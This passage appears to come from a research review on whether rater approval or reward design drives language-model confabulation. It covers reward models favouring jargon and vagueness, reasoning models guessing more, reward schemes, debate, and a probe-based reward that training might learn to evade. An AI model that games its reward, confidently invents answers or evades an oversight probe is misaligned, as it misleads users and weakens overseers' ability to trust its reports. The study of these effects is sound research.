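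On average, people mildly disliked the five features, while the reward models favored them. The mean correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for the reward models' choices.

In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may come with better information in ordinary answers, so a rater who chooses the better information also appears to choose the jargon. The reward model can then learn to give higher scores for jargon itself. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues held the rest of the answer roughly constant, people usually preferred the plain version.

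People and reward models may have made different choices partly because the judges in the experiment were not the people who had labelled the training data. This matters most for vagueness, where the reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and their choices differed from the experts' on more than half of the pairs. Either the models learned the labels incorrectly, or they correctly learned the preferences of raters who did not know the field. People also disagreed with one another, most often about length, so no reward model could have matched every choice.

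A preference for vague answers would discourage confabulation in the strict sense, since a confabulation is specific, but it would not make a model honest. Broad statements are harder to prove wrong, and a model that has learned to make them can avoid both inventing a date and admitting that it doesn't know one. The experiment did not test assertive wording, the feature that matters most to the view that lay approval rewards confident invention.

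These results complicate the case for hiring better raters. An expert who prefers a correct answer for its content may still teach the reward model to reward the technical terms in it, which a language model can produce without the knowledge behind them. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The reward model's disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, with almost no loss on a standard test of reward models. It fell by only about 3 points for length, which could be due to chance, and rose slightly for lists and flattery. The method works only for faults that developers can name and add to an answer. They could add invented names and dates in the same way, but the reward model would learn to reject other invented names and dates only if it had some way to distinguish them from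 real ones.

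## Does it help to choose other raters or to help them check?

Raters judge facts more accurately when they can see good evidence, but there is little direct evidence on whether this, or hiring different raters, leads the trained model to make fewer invented claims. A decisive experiment on hiring would have lay raters and specialists compare the same answers from one model, train a separate copy of that model on each group's choices, and count the invented claims in each copy's answers. The closest studies do only part of this. Some train a model on selected raters without a comparison group, and others measure only how well people judge.

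### Raters who agree with the researchers

DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, answers questions from Google search results and supports each answer with a quotation. To select raters for its training, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*) gave paid contractors a set of comparisons that the researchers had also judged, and kept those who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time. These "super raters" supplied all the training data, including about 33,000 rated pairs of answers.

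The ratings improved GopherCite's answers. On 115 short factual questions, raters found 50% of its answers plausible and supported after supervised fine-tuning, and 61% after reinforcement learning. When the reward model instead picked the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned model, 80% met that standard, close to the 84% for answers and passages that people had chosen. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" in place of the 30% of answers with the lowest reward-model scores, the figure for the remaining answers rose to about 90%, so a reward model trained on ratings can detect at least some unsupported answers.

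However, Menick and colleagues did not train a version on unselected raters, so we don't know how much the selection helped. They chose the super raters for agreeing with the researchers themselves, although Lodoen and Orchard describe them as people who agreed with experts. This works if the researchers can judge the answers well, as they probably can when the question is whether a quotation supports a claim. It could fail badly in medicine. Suppose the researchers are right about 80% of a set of medical comparisons. A doctor who is right every time would agree with them on only 80% and fail the test, while a lay rater who shares all their misconceptions would pass.

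### Matching raters to questions

The earlier example of specialists from ten fields suggested that developers gain more by sending each question to the right specialist than by hiring people with better qualifications. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested a version of this idea with simulated teachers instead of people. The tasks were to balance a pole on a moving cart and to make a two-legged figure walk. Four teachers compared pairs of attempts, and each judged reliably only in part of the task, according to

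P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(k · (r(A) − r(B)))

where k is the teacher's expertise on that comparison. If attempt A is better by one point, a teacher with k = 3 prefers it 95% of the time and one with k = 1 prefers it 73% of the time. A teacher with k = 0 is guessing.

Sending each comparison to the teacher with the highest k instead of a random teacher raised the average final score on the walking task from 259 to 890. On the pole task the score rose from 396 to 756, but this gain is less certain because results varied so much between the five runs.

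The simulation gave the algorithm every teacher's k, but a developer would have to estimate it, for instance by testing raters on questions with known answers. The simulated teachers without expertise also guessed at random, whereas a lay rater drawn to a persuasive invention does worse than guessing, as if k were negative. At k = −1, the rater prefers the better answer only 27% of the time. Because such errors reverse the reward for truth rather than just weakening it, as random errors do, matching may matter more for confabulation than it did in the simulation.

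### Specialists' preferences in medicine

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) lists the high cost of ratings, the small number of expert raters and privacy concerns as obstacles to training medical models on specialists' ratings. Asking specialists only about difficult cases can reduce the number of ratings needed. For *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for testing models on psychiatric consultations, clinicians reviewed sets of five candidate evaluations that the evaluating model was unsure about, and the researchers trained the model further on the clinicians' choices. That model grades consultations rather than advising patients, so this work provides no direct evidence about confabulation in medical answers.

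A cheaper method skips specialists' comparisons and treats an existing reference answer as the preferred one. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examines this practice in models that interpret medical images. The models learned to recognise the style of the reference answers, so they became better at ranking the preferred answer first while their clinical accuracy stalled. The researchers changed the training to put more of the reward on medical phrases, which raised average scores by 5.3 points for one model and 4.7 for another compared with ordinary direct preference optimisation.

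*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) also describes a mismatch between algorithmic improvement and the quality of clinical decisions, in a project that trained one version of its model on experts' preferences. A developer who hires specialists therefore still has to measure accuracy directly.

### Showing raters the source

Developers can also make checking easier. An early example is OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and quotes passages from it. Raters judged whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did not ask them to research the facts themselves, because they considered this difficult and subjective. The raters were mostly graduates, earned an hourly wage and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the researchers 74% of the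 time, compared with about 63% for Anthropic's crowdworkers, although the tasks and the treatment of ties differed.

In an example from GopherCite, someone asked for the date the pubs ran dry in "9-3", a poem about a rugby match. The model answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines from the poem that contained no date. Raters did not need to know anything about rugby to see the problem, and they marked the answer as plausible but unsupported.

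But a real quotation can support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported, although their comments suggest they knew such claims were not literally true. GopherCite's software allowed only word-for-word quotations, which prevented invented quotations but not misleading ones.

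On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, 22% of GopherCite's answers were truthful, compared with 31% for the original Gopher model with a suitable prompt. Both models gave truthful and informative answers to 21% or 22% of the questions. Almost all of the difference came from abstentions and other uninformative replies, which the benchmark counts as truthful. Gopher gave such replies to about 10% of the questions, and GopherCite to almost none. Having to supply a quotation may discourage honest answers, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, and none can support "I don't know".

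WebGPT did better than GopherCite on the same benchmark and also improved on GPT-3, with 75% of its answers truthful and 54% both truthful and informative. WebGPT's raters had to judge whether sources were trustworthy, while GopherCite accepted whatever pages Google returned. This may explain part of the difference between the two, though the models and evaluations also differed. WebGPT still sometimes relied on poor sources, and once told a user that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

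Neither project measured how often its model made things up before and after training on ratings. Nakano and colleagues believe that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. Access to the web would probably have reduced hallucination regardless of who rated the answers. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their method rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if the rest of the evidence contradicts them.

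### Working with an unreliable model

A rater could ask a model for help instead of reading sources. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get correct answers from a model that was often wrong. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story from QuALITY, too little time to read the whole story. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model however they liked but could not search the web.

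| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best method tested | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone. Participants learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to test each option in a new conversation so that the model would not just produce arguments for what it had already written. On the reading task, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

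These results come from four people per task and 100 questions per condition, after the researchers excluded one unusually successful person from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Raters who judge new answers for training usually do not get this feedback. Access to the model raised average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, and even at the highest confidence the scale allowed, the combined vote was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted confident false claims that they did not know enough to question.

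Debate gives the rater a second model with a reason to expose such claims. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The judges could not read the story, but genuine quotations from it were marked. Other judges heard from a single model, which was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single model and 88% with debate. People who could read the story had scored at least 89% in earlier work.

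Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by selecting the arguments most likely to win approval. When the judge was a language model, this made its judgments more accurate in debates but less accurate when it heard from only one adviser. Training on approval is usually closer to the single-adviser setup, since the model is rewarded for pleasing a rater and nobody argues the other side. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect in people, who accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it had been trained for approval.

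Debate would be less useful for an obscure fact with no available source. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a model defending a wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. If two models argued about an undocumented siege, for example, both might invent their accounts.

Later results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended the method to claims about COVID-19, with judges who held different prior beliefs, and found that it helped. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that the most confident judges were right less than half the time, in experiments that included deliberately manipulated debates. Judges who reported more debating experience were no more accurate.

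### When help makes raters agree with the model

The information an assistant displays affects whether people keep checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The workers could search the web, but the researchers had not chosen them for their skill at checking facts. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majority votes 81%. An AI fact-checker that could also search the web was right 88% of the time.

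The fact-checker was much less reliable on the 280 sentences it was least sure about. It judged 61% of them correctly, while people judged 71% correctly. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. This rose to 91.3% when people could see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found. When they could also see its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. But as people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the fact-checker's opinions made them less accurate.

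In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help with 416 raters and 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning and AI behavior. Some raters saw up to three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason. Others worked with a Gemini model that split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the divided question.

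These averages conceal a large change in which questions people got right:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong (list of answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong (divided question) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With help, people did better on the questions that the models got right but corrected fewer of the models' errors. That tradeoff is bad for training, because developers need raters mainly to catch errors. In the earlier scoring example, guessing was the better strategy unless raters caught at least 31% of wrong answers. If these percentages are a fair measure of how many errors raters catch, raters would reach that threshold without help but not with it.

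Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change. On one set of factual questions, for example, accuracy was 26 points lower with the list of answers, but the assistant could not search the web. Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence also didn't help on average, although it did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. The two studies suggest that developers should show raters evidence rather than suggested answers, and should measure how many of the model's errors raters catch as well as their overall accuracy.

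### A separate score for accuracy

Wu and Aji also asked GPT-4 to judge accuracy separately, as their crowdworkers and graduates had done. The ratings imply the following chances that a short correct answer would beat a long answer with several minor errors:

| Judge | One overall choice | Choice on accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 41% | 40% |
| Graduates | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 72% |

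Asking about accuracy separately greatly improved GPT-4's choices but made almost no difference to people's. GPT-4 had sometimes noted the errors in a long answer and still preferred it, so asking only about accuracy stopped the extra detail from outweighing the errors. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it had written the answers and most of the errors, which the researchers then edited.

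Separate ratings also have to affect the reward. WebGPT's raters marked how well the sources supported individual claims, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on their overall verdicts. Nakano and colleagues tried training it to predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not significantly improve its predictions of raters' choices. They did not report whether it got better at recognising false answers, which would be the main reason to use those ratings.

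### The limits of expert raters

Careful rating by specialists is expensive. WebGPT's roughly 21,500 comparisons, at ten minutes each, would take about 3,600 hours. That would cost about $90,000 at a hypothetical $25 an hour, or about $720,000 at a hypothetical $200 an hour for specialists. Giving specialists less time would save money, but hurried raters may miss small inventions, as Wu and Aji's graduates did. A general-purpose chatbot would also need specialists in many fields.

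Experts also disagree about facts. When expert evaluators checked claims for *NewsBench* (2026), a test of the quality of AI news reporting, their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They recorded their reasoning as well as their verdicts, so the researchers could work out why the evaluators disagreed. Such disagreement weakens the training signal but does not reverse it as long as most experts prefer the true answer.

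A developer can't tell from agreement alone whether raters are right. Suppose two raters independently judge whether claims are true, and each is right with probability p. They agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two raters making independent true-or-false judgements agree about 73% of the time when each is right 84% of the time, but also when each is right only 16% of the time. Raters who all fall for the same kinds of invention can therefore agree as often as raters who recognise them.

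## Do models fabricate less when ratings are replaced by checks?

Models trained on verifiable rewards confabulate less, but only when the reward scores a wrong answer lower than an abstention. When only correct answers are rewarded, confabulation can become more common, even though there is no rater to persuade. If lay approval were the main cause of confabulation, it should fall in both cases.

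### More answers, right and wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It had trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning. Yet OpenAI reported in their system card, its published account of the models' tests and risks, that both hallucinated more than o1, an earlier model in the same series. PersonQA, one of the tests, asks for public facts about people:

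| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones, but said the cause needed more research.

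The SimpleQA figures for o3 and o4-mini add up to about 100%, so the percentages are probably shares of all questions. If so, o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 left 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more false ones. If each correct answer earns one point, o3 scores higher when false answers carry no penalty, but o1 scores higher when each false answer loses more than about 0.7 points. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary scoring encourages guessing.

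The results fit poorly with the view that lay approval is the main cause of fabrication, but they don't compare ratings with checks. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning too, and its description of the training doesn't specify the rewards. The training data for the series also included material from users and human trainers. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA.

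### How a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, made a more controlled comparison by training the same small models with different rewards. They used a common algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

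Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question it knows little about. One is a lucky guess, three are wrong and four are abstentions. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 point to the lucky guess and −1 to everything else, so the average is −0.75. Training makes the guess more likely and the other answers less likely, with the same penalty for an abstention as for a wrong answer. If none of the eight is right, they all score −1 and the model learns nothing from the question. Abstaining therefore never scores higher than inventing an answer, and it becomes less likely whenever a guess succeeds.

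A three-way reward gives 0 for an abstention. The average reward in the same group is then −0.25. Because 0 is above that average, training makes abstentions more likely, and it makes wrong answers less likely. In general, training makes abstentions more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group.

Wei and colleagues trained the models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three others. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory, were:

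| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced more correct answers, more wrong ones and no abstentions, much as in o3. It also produced more wrong answers than RLHF, as it did in a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, with 70.6% wrong compared with 62.5% under RLHF. When the models had retrieved documents to read, the gap narrowed for Qwen and reversed slightly for Llama. The comparison includes only one version of RLHF and doesn't isolate the effect of lay raters, but it is evidence that replacing preferences with a check is not enough to reduce fabrication.

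With the three-way reward, the share of wrong answers fell by more than half while the share of correct ones barely changed. Raising the reward for abstaining makes the model abstain more often. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2, which is 25% when a is −0.5, 50% when a is 0 and 75% when a is 0.5. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions at these three settings, and gave wrong answers on 27%, 19% and 16%.

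The experiment also supports John Schulman's claim that imitation can teach a model how to express doubt but not when to do so. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to reply "I don't know" to every training question that the model had failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts. This copy abstained on 91% of arithmetic word problems, which were not part of the training, although the original model had solved 83% of them. The copy trained with the three-way reward solved 85% and abstained on 3%.

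In this method, a language model judges whether each new answer matches the benchmark's reference answer. The reference may be wrong or out of date, and most questions that people ask a chatbot have no reference answer. The matching can also fail. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. The rule may have rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. If a checker accepts only 40% of correct answers, and an answer scores +1 when accepted and −1 when rejected, even an answer that is certain to be right scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, and abstaining scores higher. This is the opposite of the problem with lay raters, who encourage fabrication when they accept too many wrong answers.

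### Rewards for honest confidence

Another approach lets the model guess but rewards it for stating how likely the guess is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence with every answer and used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts.

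If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Average reward if the chance is 20% | Average reward if the chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 50% | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| 80% | −0.32 | 0.64 |
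| 100% | −0.60 | 0.60 |

A model that reports its confidence honestly earns p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other ways of scoring forecasts lack this property. Suppose a logarithmic score replaced the squared term, adding ln(q) for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest guess with a 20% chance of being right would then earn about −0.30 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer it knew to be false and state zero confidence, which would earn 0.

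Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On these questions, a reward for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a gap of 37 percentage points. Adding the Brier score to the reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 3 points. On six datasets the model had not been trained on, the gap was 40 points before training. It rose to 46 with the correctness reward and fell to 21 with the combined reward, which is still large.

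The combined reward doesn't teach the model to abstain, because even a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns slightly more than nothing. The model still gives the invented date, with a low confidence score beside it. By the definition used here, the labelled guess is not a confabulation, because the model doesn't present it as known. But it can still mislead readers unless they notice the score or the developer hides answers below a set confidence level.

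An answer to these questions counted as true if it exactly matched the reference answer. The model therefore learned to predict whether the checker would accept its answer, so its predictions are only as reliable as the checker. If lay raters did the checking, the same formula would teach the model to state how likely they were to approve its answer.

### Correcting preferences that favour a falsehood

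A developer can also keep people's preferences and correct them only where they conflict with the facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers an elaborate answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia to a plain "Canberra". Ordinary direct preference optimisation would teach the model to name Sydney.

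Their method labels each answer as factual or hallucinated and swaps the preference whenever the rater chose a hallucinated answer over a factual one. If both answers have the same label, the rater's choice stands. The method also adds a margin to pairs in which only one answer is factual, so that training pushes the model to favour that answer by an extra amount. The researchers started from about 80,000 public comparisons, labelled by people and by models, and had a language model write more false answers by inserting errors into correct ones. The final training set had 45,000 pairs.

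The experiment covered seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary preference training raised the hallucination rate in five of them and lowered it in two, leaving the average unchanged at 22%. The new method reduced the average to about 12%. Qwen3 8B improved most, from 42.4% to 8.4%. Gemma 2 2B got worse, from 9.8% to 11.6%, although the abstract describes the improvement over the original models as consistent.

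Tests on five of the models measured the effect of each part of the method. With ordinary preference training, the average hallucination rate was 20%. Correcting mistaken preferences by swapping them reduced it to 16%. Adding the margin, which makes the model learn more strongly from pairs in which one answer is false, reduced it to 13% without swapping. Doing both reduced it to 8%.

GPT-4o-mini judged factuality both when labelling the training data and when grading the main results, so a model trained on its labels may learn to match its judgements even where they are wrong. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with people's on a sample, but they didn't always measure factuality. One prompt was a request for help bypassing an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave a compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer promoted illegal actions, and gave a refusal 9. Some of the measured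 improvement may therefore reflect better refusals.

The gain was also much smaller on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts. The average hallucination rate there was 3.5% before training, 4.5% after ordinary preference training and 3.1% after the new method. Stronger evidence comes from TruthfulQA, which scores responses against fixed answers. On its multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy was 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary preference training and 58.5% after the new method.

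The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived corrects the reward rather than the preference data. It applies to prompts in which the user has signalled a false belief, and subtracts the following amount from every answer that agrees:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average values of the weight e^(β·r) for agreeing and correcting answers, respectively, under the base policy. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy RLHF would have produced without the penalty.

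The right penalty depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose every correction scores 0, 90% of agreeing answers score −1, and the other 10% score 4. At β = 0.2 the formula gives no penalty, because light optimisation already makes agreement rarer. At β = 1 the penalty is about 1.8, and at β = 3 it is about 3.2. A penalty chosen for light training would therefore be too small for heavier training. Even the right penalty only stops agreement from increasing, so if the base policy often agrees with false beliefs, the trained model will too.

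Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, and they describe this part of their work as theoretical. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty when selecting the best of several answers. To apply the penalty, someone has to know that the user's belief is false, and a detector has to recognise when an answer agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit, as when an answer includes only the facts that suit the user, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

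### Rewards read from inside the model

Checking a long answer takes a lot of work because it may contain dozens of claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) reduced this work by computing a reward from a model's internal activity. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, identify claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B and label each as supported or hallucinated. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict those labels from Gemma's internal activity as it processed the text.

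When a probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. Computing these rewards over the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini instead of the probes would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system reduced hallucinated claims by 58%, but most of the reduction depended on monitoring the model as it wrote. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the unfinished answer, which made the rest of it more accurate. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, each chosen as the best of 32 attempts. Only 10 came from the trained model inventing less by default. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so this improvement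 did not come from saying less. The same monitoring and corrections reduced hallucinated claims by roughly 31% when applied to the original model without further training.

Gemini used searches to judge whether claims were true, and it also graded the results, though the researchers audited some of its labels by hand. The probes are less accurate than Gemini. In use, the monitoring caught 56% of the false claims, and Gemma properly corrected or retracted 58% of those. The method also works only if the model has some internal sign that a claim is doubtful. A developer can't assume that a usable sign exists, because the detector that Wen and colleagues tried on their RLHF model did little better than guessing.

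Training against a probe could teach a model to make false claims that the probe no longer detects. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not alter that copy's internal activity. They saw no sign of evasion but say it might appear with more training.

### Fabrication in leading models

Wei and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on their four benchmarks. They compared them with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, before and after training with the three-way reward:

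| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | 28.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three-way reward | 50.9% | 21.0% | 28.1% |

GPT-5 answered many more questions correctly than the original Llama model, but it gave wrong answers almost as often because it seldom abstained. A more knowledgeable model can still fabricate answers if it attempts nearly every question.

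Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty metric, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. The tests covered factual hallucinations and resistance to false premises and to pressure to give in. The card's definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The change from o1 to o3 was similar but larger. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But in testing Claude Opus 5, it found a surprising number of cases of the model confidently giving answers it was unsure about.

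Some published results are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an internal hallucination benchmark, but Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without the questions or the rules for counting abstentions, outsiders can't tell whether a lower hallucination rate means a model knows more, abstains more or was given an easier test.

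None of these results can be attributed to a change of reward alone. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes reducing hallucination as a core aim of Mythos Preview's training, but a developer can pursue that aim through example answers, preference data or verifiable rewards. New models also usually differ in size and pretraining data. Wei and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the reward matters, because they changed it while keeping the model and the questions the same. However, their models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the questions all had short, known answers. For an open-ended request, such as a biography of a minor historical figure, someone still has to decide which claims are true before a program can reward them.
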